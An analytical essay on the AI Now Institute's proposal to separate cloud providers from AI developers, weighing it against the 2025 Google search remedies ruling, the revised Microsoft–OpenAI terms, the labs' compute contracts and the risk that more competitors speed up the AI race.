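In November 2024 the DOJ asked the court to make Google give up its stakes in AI companies that might compete with it in search, which would have included Anthropic. In March 2025 the department dropped that request and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. It said a ban could have unintended consequences while the market was still changing.

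The institute mentions the revision but values the first version as a sign of the "bold action" required. The DOJ's proposal was much narrower than the institute's. It applied to one company, which a judge had already found broke the law, and it protected competition in the market that company had monopolised. The institute's ban would cover every hyperscaler without any such finding. The DOJ's retreat from its own proposal is a reason to doubt the institute's broader ban.

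### What the rules would do to Google

Google is a good test case for the programme because it operates in every layer of the AI industry. It designs chips, sells cloud services, makes Gemini, runs the leading search engine and owns part of Anthropic.

Google could not keep both its cloud business and Gemini. Under the divestment rule, it would have to make Google Cloud an independent company. The two companies would then have to agree on who owned the data centres and how much Google would pay to use them.

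The remaining company would run a search and advertising business and also make a foundation model. The institute would keep model companies out of other markets "related to AI", but it does not define the phrase. Google could keep using Gemini in search under a narrow reading, but a broad reading would require Gemini to become a third company and sell its model to Google on the same terms as to everyone else. The broad reading better fits the institute's concern about routes to customers.

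The rules do not assign the chips to anyone. Google Cloud could apparently continue to design them, but no chip designer could invest in Anthropic. Google would also have to give up its Anthropic shares because it is a hyperscaler. A ban on shared directors would change little, because Google's shares reportedly carry no votes.

The conduct rules would apply to whatever companies emerged. Google Cloud would have to offer Anthropic and Gemini's owner equal terms for similar purchases, and it could not use what it learned by hosting Anthropic to build a rival product. Gemini would have to work on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. An AI search company that lost business because Google favoured Gemini could sue, but it would have to prove the harm.

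Nvidia would lose much less. It would have to stop investing in AI developers, but it could keep selling chips to all of them, and nothing in the tool kit directly addresses its dominance in AI chips. The rule might not cover Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave, because CoreWeave rents out computing power and does not develop models.

OpenAI and Anthropic would gain cloud suppliers that did not compete with them, but lose those suppliers as investors. OpenAI would probably also have to leave Stargate, its data-centre venture, and on a broad reading of the programme both labs might have to separate their chatbots and coding tools from their models. Kak and her co-authors aim the programme at Big Tech, but it would therefore also break up the companies most likely to challenge Big Tech.

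### Why separation rather than supervision

Brennan, Kak and Myers West prefer rules that a regulator can apply without continuously inspecting a company. The AI Now Institute repeats its 2023 criticism of audits, noting that they depend on well-staffed regulators. Only two federal agencies, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were known to have in-house teams able to investigate AI, and both had lost many of those staff by the time of the report.

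Separation also gives a company less reason to cheat, because a cloud provider that owns no model has none of its own to favour. If the provider does own one, a ban on self-preferencing requires someone to check how it allocates chips, sets prices and schedules repairs. The weaker incentive is the best argument for separation, but separated companies would still need supervision. An independent cloud company could sign an exclusive contract with one large lab, and regulators would have to decide when a business counts as a foundation-model company. The tool kit also includes conduct rules, so it evidently does not treat separation as sufficient.

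Separation also leaves the number of cloud companies unchanged. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spun off their cloud businesses, three companies would still dominate the market, and each could still charge high prices.

### Why more companies or public compute would not be enough

The AI Now Institute doubts that new entrants can solve the problem while AI depends on ever larger models. It cites the example of CoreWeave, which presented itself as a solution to the shortage of compute. When CoreWeave prepared to go public in 2025, its filings showed heavy debts and a dependence on Microsoft and other Big Tech customers, some of which it was trying to compete with.

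It makes a similar criticism of public compute. In 2021 a federal commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that consolidation in AI threatened American competitiveness. The commission's remedy became the National AI Research Resource, meant to give researchers computing power and data. The original plan relied on contracts with licensed cloud providers, so public money would have gone to the companies whose power it was supposed to offset. The pilot that opened in January 2024 relied partly on donations. Amazon supported at least 20 projects with cloud credits, and Nvidia gave $24 million of computing on a service that partly used data centres belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

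The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the pilot helped more than 300 researchers. Its criticism applies best to public compute that the government rents or is given. A state-owned computer cluster would still need chips, probably from Nvidia, but not a hyperscaler. New York and California have pursued projects closer to this model, and the institute wants campaigners to influence them.

The paper's deeper objection is to large-scale AI itself. It argues that "rejecting the current paradigm of large-scale AI is necessary" and calls this "the quiet part that we must say out loud". It favours funding other lines of research instead, including technology that nobody would call AI.

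This view fits awkwardly with a programme to promote competition. If separation worked as intended, labs would get compute on fairer terms and probably build more large models. The institute also wants to stop new large data centres until rules protect local communities. Whatever its environmental merits, a halt would make existing data centres more valuable, and the hyperscalers own many of them.

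The two aims are compatible if the goal is to reduce private power and competition is only one means to it. Kak and Myers West argued in 2023 that some competition harms the public. But a programme aimed at reducing private power cannot rest on antitrust's usual promise of more and cheaper output. People who fear dangerous AI also worry that more labs with easier access to compute would race each other and take less care. The AI Now Institute answers mainly that warnings of existential risk exaggerate what AI can do and help the industry to sell it. This does not address the concern of people who think the systems are becoming dangerous.

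### The main objections

Separation would lose some of the efficiency of integrated companies, and the tool kit does not estimate how much. A company that designs its chips, data centres and models together can fit each to the others. It can also avoid adding several markups to the same product. If a chip costs $100 to make, and a chip designer and a separate cloud company each add 50%, an AI lab pays $225. A single company that adds 50% once charges $150. But integrated companies do not always pass such savings on, and they may use their position to exclude cheaper rivals.

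The AI Now Institute cites Arm, the British chip designer, as evidence that companies do well when regulators prevent consolidation. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm in 2022 after regulators opposed it, and Arm later sold shares to the public and beat its earnings forecasts. This shows that Arm could thrive alone, but it is weak evidence about the effects of splitting a company whose parts already work together.

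A ban on hyperscaler investment would have removed OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest source of money. Big Tech companies provided two-thirds of all investment in generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to figures the AI Now Institute cites. In 2024 OpenAI lost about $5 billion and Anthropic spent $5.6 billion more than it took in. By March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so established labs could probably raise more money from other investors. A young lab without a product, as OpenAI was in 2019, would find that harder.

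Some venture capitalists support stronger antitrust enforcement against Big Tech but want start-ups to remain free to sell themselves to Big Tech, since investors often get their money back that way. The AI Now Institute dismisses this agenda as a way to protect investors' portfolios. Even if it is right, investors who expect fewer buyers will put less money into start-ups.

Opponents of breaking up Big Tech also cite the race with China. In 2023, the AI Now Institute traced how people used the race as an argument in debates about antitrust, privacy and industrial policy. Two years later, it reported that Google planned to tell a court that breaking up the company would harm national security. It also noted that the Trump administration had continued the antitrust cases against Google and Meta while giving the AI industry almost complete freedom. The institute did not expect those cases to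 weaken the industry's power.

The institute replies that concentration is itself a security risk. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers in hospitals, airports and government offices around the world. The outage is a good argument for having more suppliers, but separating cloud businesses from model developers would not increase the number of cloud providers.

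It also relies on a comparison by Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. In March 2024 she called the aircraft maker Boeing the "single best example" of why protecting a national champion can be catastrophic, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It ‘Too Big to Fail’* (2024). She said that Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997 removed its last domestic competitor, and that quality suffered because Boeing no longer had to fear losing customers.

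ITIF's *Lina Khan’s Defective Critique of Boeing as “National Champion”* (2024) shows that the history does not support her argument. Four of the five FTC commissioners who reviewed the merger thought McDonnell Douglas no longer mattered as a competitor in commercial aircraft. Boeing also faced Airbus, whose share of the world market had doubled in a decade to about a third, and Boeing kept losing ground to it after the merger. ITIF accepts that the merger may have damaged Boeing by putting financial managers in charge of engineers, but that is a different explanation from a lack of competition.

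Boeing is therefore poor evidence for breaking up Google, and no better for protecting it, because Boeing's size and importance to the country did not keep it competitive. DeepSeek is more relevant because it came close to the American leaders with far less compute. This suggests that having a few very large companies does not guarantee a lead over China, though it does not show that smaller American companies would have done better.

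### Milder and allied programmes

Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offers a milder approach in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025). He also thinks that integrated incumbents can use their position to hold back rivals, but he treats competition as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI and wants the government to manage market power without a general ban on integration. That approach would keep more of the efficiencies and the funding, but it would depend on continuous oversight that Kak and her co-authors do not trust regulators to provide.

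Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, both law professors, hold views closer to Kak's. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they draw on the rules that governed railways, telephone networks and other utilities. They support separating layers of the AI supply chain, requiring equal treatment of customers, and adding a public option, a government-run service that competes with private ones. A public cloud could put pressure on prices even if only three large private clouds remained, which separation alone would not do. Kak and her co-authors also prefer rules set in advance but doubt that a public option can help while it supports the same large-scale AI.

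## Court rulings, new deals and the market since September 2025

On 2 September 2025, three months after *Artificial Power* appeared, federal judge Amit Mehta decided what Google had to do about its search monopoly. He had found in August 2024 that Google kept the monopoly illegally, mainly by paying Apple, phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. His 2025 decision tested whether an American court would break up a Big Tech company while AI was changing its market.

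### The Google search ruling

The DOJ had dropped its request that Google give up its stakes in AI companies, but it still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and, if other remedies failed, its Android operating system. Mehta refused to order either sale, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) explained, and relied on behavioural remedies. The table draws partly on a report by Fortune (2025).

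| What the DOJ asked for | What Mehta decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
| Possible later sale of Android | Refused |
| An end to payments for default placement | Refused, but the deals may not be exclusive |
| Access for rivals to Google's search data | Granted in part. "Qualified competitors" get some index and user-interaction data, but no advertising data |
| Outside supervision | Granted. A technical committee helps to enforce the order for six years |

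In December 2025 Mehta also limited default contracts to one year.

Generative AI affected Mehta's decision in two ways. He thought OpenAI and other chatbot companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for years, which made a forced sale less necessary. DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) describes this new threat as a key part of his reasoning. But he also worried that Google might pay for dominance in chatbots as it had in search, so he applied the ban on exclusive deals to its Gemini app as well. The DOJ welcomed this, and Digiday's *Angry and disappointed, if not surprised* quotes the department's statement that the ruling recognised "the need to prevent Google from using the same anticompetitive tactics" in generative AI.

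Kate Brennan responded for the AI Now Institute the next day, objecting that Mehta had presented generative AI as "a magic solution for search competition" without examining how the search monopoly helps Google in AI. Google can train its models on trillions of search queries, put AI into dozens of popular products, and pay for risky investments out of its search revenue. She expected Google to extend its monopoly into AI.

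Mehta and Brennan could both be right, because they were looking at different markets. Mehta asked whether AI companies threatened Google's hold on search, while Brennan asked whether that hold put the AI companies themselves at risk.

The best argument for Mehta's view is that a remedy should fit the offence. Google broke the law through its contracts, and Mehta found that it had not used its ownership of Chrome or Android to impose illegal terms. A ban on payments would also have hurt the companies that receive them, such as Mozilla, whose Firefox browser depends on them, while Google might have kept most of its users and saved the money. The Knight-Georgetown Institute saw the data-sharing order as an important precedent because Mehta treated Google's scale as partly a product of its illegal conduct and made it share some of the benefit. The order partly achieves what Kak and Myers West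 wanted in 2023 for data that large companies had already collected, but it also spreads the data to more companies, which they had warned against.

Mehta's decision to allow payments for default placement is harder to defend. Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, pointed out that Google can keep buying this placement for both search and AI services, and that Mehta himself expected distributors would probably still choose Google. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta’s Act of Judicial Cowardice* (2025), Mehta also declined to stop Google from favouring its own services through Gemini, YouTube and Android, a form of self-preferencing that the AI Now Institute's tool kit would ban. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base the next generation of its AI models on Gemini. Brennan's argument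 about routes to customers would predict this, although Apple may simply have thought Gemini was the best model available.

Both sides have appealed. State enforcers argue that unless the appeals court bans the payments, Google will stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the DOJ and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

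Google and enforcers are still arguing about what the existing order requires. Google has told Mehta's court that enforcers want more than the order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Kak and Myers West warned in 2023 that behavioural remedies need constant policing, and a year of dispute over this order supports their warning.

### American enforcement in December 2026

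The judge in the DOJ's case over Google's advertising technology also refused a breakup, but ordered Google to open up its ad placement technology, as Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported. The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025 and is appealing. Counting the search case, the two agencies had tried and failed three times to break up large technology companies by September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. They still have trials ahead against Amazon and Apple.

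In both Google cases, the government proved an illegal monopoly and lost only on the remedy. That is discouraging for Kak's programme because it means that even a company that has violated the law can usually expect to avoid a breakup. That leaves Congress as the only likely route to structural separation.

The FTC's investigation of Microsoft comes closest to Kak's concerns about AI. Khan opened it shortly before she left, and Ferguson continued it. In early 2026 the agency sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The FTC wants to know whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds, and whether it unfairly bundles AI into those products. An earlier demand also reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some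 of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor.

The investigation was still open in June 2026, according to *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026). The FTC has not announced a case, and neither agency has publicly challenged a cloud-lab partnership.

The leading AI bills in Congress don't address the issue either. In December 2026 the news site Transformer reviewed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Their main provisions concern what a model can do, not who owns the cloud it runs on or who invested in the lab that built it. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

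Europe may act first. Hale (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, reported on 4 December that the European Commission was considering whether to name Amazon and Microsoft "gatekeepers" for their cloud services. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper must follow conduct rules set in advance, including limits on self-preferencing and on using business customers' data to compete with them. These rules resemble the bright-line rules in the AI Now Institute's tool kit, but they would not break up either company.

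### How Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion into a for-profit company, still controlled by its non-profit parent, and announced new terms with Microsoft. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion at the time. The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026.

| Term | Early 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
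|---|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | The right ends, and OpenAI promises to buy $250 billion more from Azure | Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner |
| Selling model access to developers | Azure only | Azure only, until artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, to 2030, without AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032 and cover later models | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
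| OpenAI's payments from revenue | Reportedly 20% | Continue until an expert panel confirms AGI | Continue to 2030, up to a total cap |

The changes removed the main threats the two companies could use against each other in early 2025. Microsoft can no longer block OpenAI's conversion, and OpenAI's board can no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring that OpenAI has built AGI.

The new deals also eased Kak's concern about exclusivity. OpenAI can buy compute wherever it likes and sell its models through Amazon, so Microsoft has much less power to obstruct its business. The companies' defenders can fairly point out that OpenAI, a lab with a popular product, negotiated its way out of restrictive terms without a merger case or a new law.

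Other concerns remain. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032 while selling products that compete with OpenAI's, and it still owns a large part of OpenAI and collects a share of its revenue. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, about nineteen times the $13 billion that the CMA counted as Microsoft's investment. But a contract of that size also makes Microsoft dependent on OpenAI. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted but undelivered commercial sales.

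### Whether AI still depends on Big Tech

Kak has not softened the claim that there is no AI without Big Tech. In 2025 she said the economy was locked into a future "where all roads lead to big tech", a remark the AI Now Institute republished.

The leading labs' finances look very different from 2023. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to a count the writer Benjamin Todd published in October. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November, in the largest initial offering on record, and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors had valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025.

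Anthropic can sell $81 billion of shares, so it doesn't need any one hyperscaler to survive. The hyperscalers also couldn't outvote its founders on most matters. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a company held by the seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the vote on those matters, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

Both labs still spend enormous sums on other companies' servers. Myers West listed OpenAI's commitments in June in testimony to a Senate committee, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026).

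| OpenAI's supplier | Reported commitment |
|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion |
| Amazon | $38 billion |

Amazon and Microsoft account for 47% of this total. Adding the $100 billion expansion that OpenAI and Amazon agreed to in February 2026 raises the hyperscalers' share to 55%. OpenAI also buys computing power from Google, but the amount isn't public. Oracle tops the list, which shows that a lab can find a very large supplier outside the three hyperscalers, though Oracle is itself a large company.

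Anthropic relies on the hyperscalers more heavily. In November 2025 it promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, and in April 2026 it promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. It also uses Google's chips on a large scale.

Investment has followed the contracts, with Microsoft agreeing to put up to $5 billion into Anthropic and Amazon up to $50 billion into OpenAI. Both companies now back both labs, and Google also owns part of Anthropic. A lab with several backers depends less on any one of them, but the same few companies profit whichever lab succeeds and have less reason to want the labs to undercut each other. Merger law is poorly suited to this pattern because it mostly examines one deal at a time. The overlapping investments are therefore a stronger reason to review partnerships as a group than Microsoft's original deal with OpenAI was.

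The cloud market is hardly more competitive than before. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated that Amazon had 29% of it in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The AI Now Institute researchers Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari argued in 2026 that Europe cannot become independent in AI while it relies on these three companies. Building a rival is also getting more expensive. Myers West told the Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, more than twice what they had planned for 2025.

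That spending tests the AI Now Institute's claim that the cloud owners are "best positioned to win the AI race". *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Michigan pension fund accuses Microsoft of concealing a slowdown at Azure and rising AI costs before its shares fell in January 2026 and lost $357 billion in value. The accusation is unproven, but it is a reminder that owning data centres brings losses if customers do not use them.

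Myers West now makes much the same point. She told the senators that technology companies were borrowing heavily and investing in one another, and that many of their plans depended on revenue that OpenAI and a few other labs had yet to earn. If she is right, Big Tech is powerful but could also be hurt if the labs fail, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that it wins either way.

The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the American leaders, but they give businesses that can accept the lag a real alternative to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A business using one still needs servers, but it doesn't have to rent them from a hyperscaler. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reported that by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the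 testing company Artificial Analysis. China has a similar concentration problem, since Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, which runs the country's largest cloud.

The slogan is therefore more accurate about computing power than about control. Almost nobody offers AI to hundreds of millions of people without using a very large company's data centres. But the two most successful labs grew as customers of Big Tech and now compete with it, and one of them is worth more than $1 trillion.

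### Kak's argument in 2026

Kak's writing and interviews in 2026 dealt more with public money and political power than with breakups. In April, Glickman, Kak and Myers West (2026) argued in *The Great AI Grift* that the Trump administration was repeating with AI the mistakes that earlier governments had made with semiconductors. From Reagan to Clinton, the government gave American chipmakers subsidies, favourable trade deals and exemptions from antitrust law. Kak and her co-authors say this leniency let Intel monopolise its field and then stagnate, until the government bought a 10% stake in 2025 to shore it up.

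Intel is a better example than Boeing because it dominated its market for years before falling behind. But Taiwan's TSMC, which overtook it in manufacturing, began with government money and now makes most of the world's advanced chips. State support and concentration cannot fully explain Intel's decline if TSMC thrived with both. American enforcers also took some action, since the FTC sued Intel in 2009 and settled the next year.

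The article's assessment of the labs' business prospects has not held up well. Glickman and colleagues wrote that AI companies were struggling to establish their business lines, but three months later the two largest labs had reached the combined revenue Todd counted.

On 27 August Kak appeared on the news programme Democracy Now! after Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had designed addictive products it knew would harm children. She called the settlement the least Meta could do and said that governments could not rely on fines and lawsuits after the harm had happened. She wanted "rules that go to the root cause of the business model" (Democracy Now!, *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate*, 2026). She was talking about social media, but she gives the same reason for wanting bright-line rules in AI.

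In October Kak discussed the consolidation of power among technology companies, and what she sees as a slow public bailout of AI, on the programme Agents of Tech. The same month her organisation, the AI Now Institute, co-hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York, where the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the state's moratorium on data centres, according to the institute's *Press* page. Kak had recently served on Mamdani's transition team. Because the federal government is unwilling to separate the companies and the courts have refused to, local decisions about data centres give the institute a more immediate way to limit the companies.

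### More competitors and a faster race

People who fear dangerous AI already worry that easier access to compute could add labs to the race. It could also make it harder for the labs to agree to slow down.

That concern became more practical on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that labs could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model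 capable.

A voluntary agreement gets weaker as more companies join. Suppose each lab has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others. The chance that every lab keeps its promise is 86% with three labs but only 60% with ten. The real odds may be worse, because one lab's breach gives the others a reason to break theirs.

Kak's colleagues could reply that a handful of companies are already racing. Myers West blamed the industry's "race to the bottom" partly on how concentrated the market is. Parts of the institute's programme would also slow the race, since banning hyperscaler investment would leave labs with less money and halting new data centres would leave them with less compute. After separation, a cloud company with no model of its own might also be a more trustworthy monitor of what labs train. So it isn't clear that the whole programme would speed AI up, though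 the rules on fair access to compute probably would.

The AI Now Institute has little faith in safety rules that come from the industry. In the August interview, Kak said that the era of looking to technology executives for answers to social and political questions was over. In November, before Altman and Brockman made their proposal, Brennan dismissed an OpenAI executive's policy essay as a private company's argument for its own benefit. The institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called Anthropic's announcement of its Claude Mythos model "a marketing post". Khlaaf had a point that outsiders could not check the claims at the time, but a danger that a company has a commercial reason to advertise can still be real. By July the model had helped to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

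Antitrust law is another reason for government, rather than the labs, to set the limits. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate the Sherman Act, whatever their motives. A government limit would avoid that problem and would bind ten labs as firmly as three if the regulator had enough inspectors. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a rule fits Kak's preference for public rules over company promises and would meet much of the safety objection to breaking up Big Tech.
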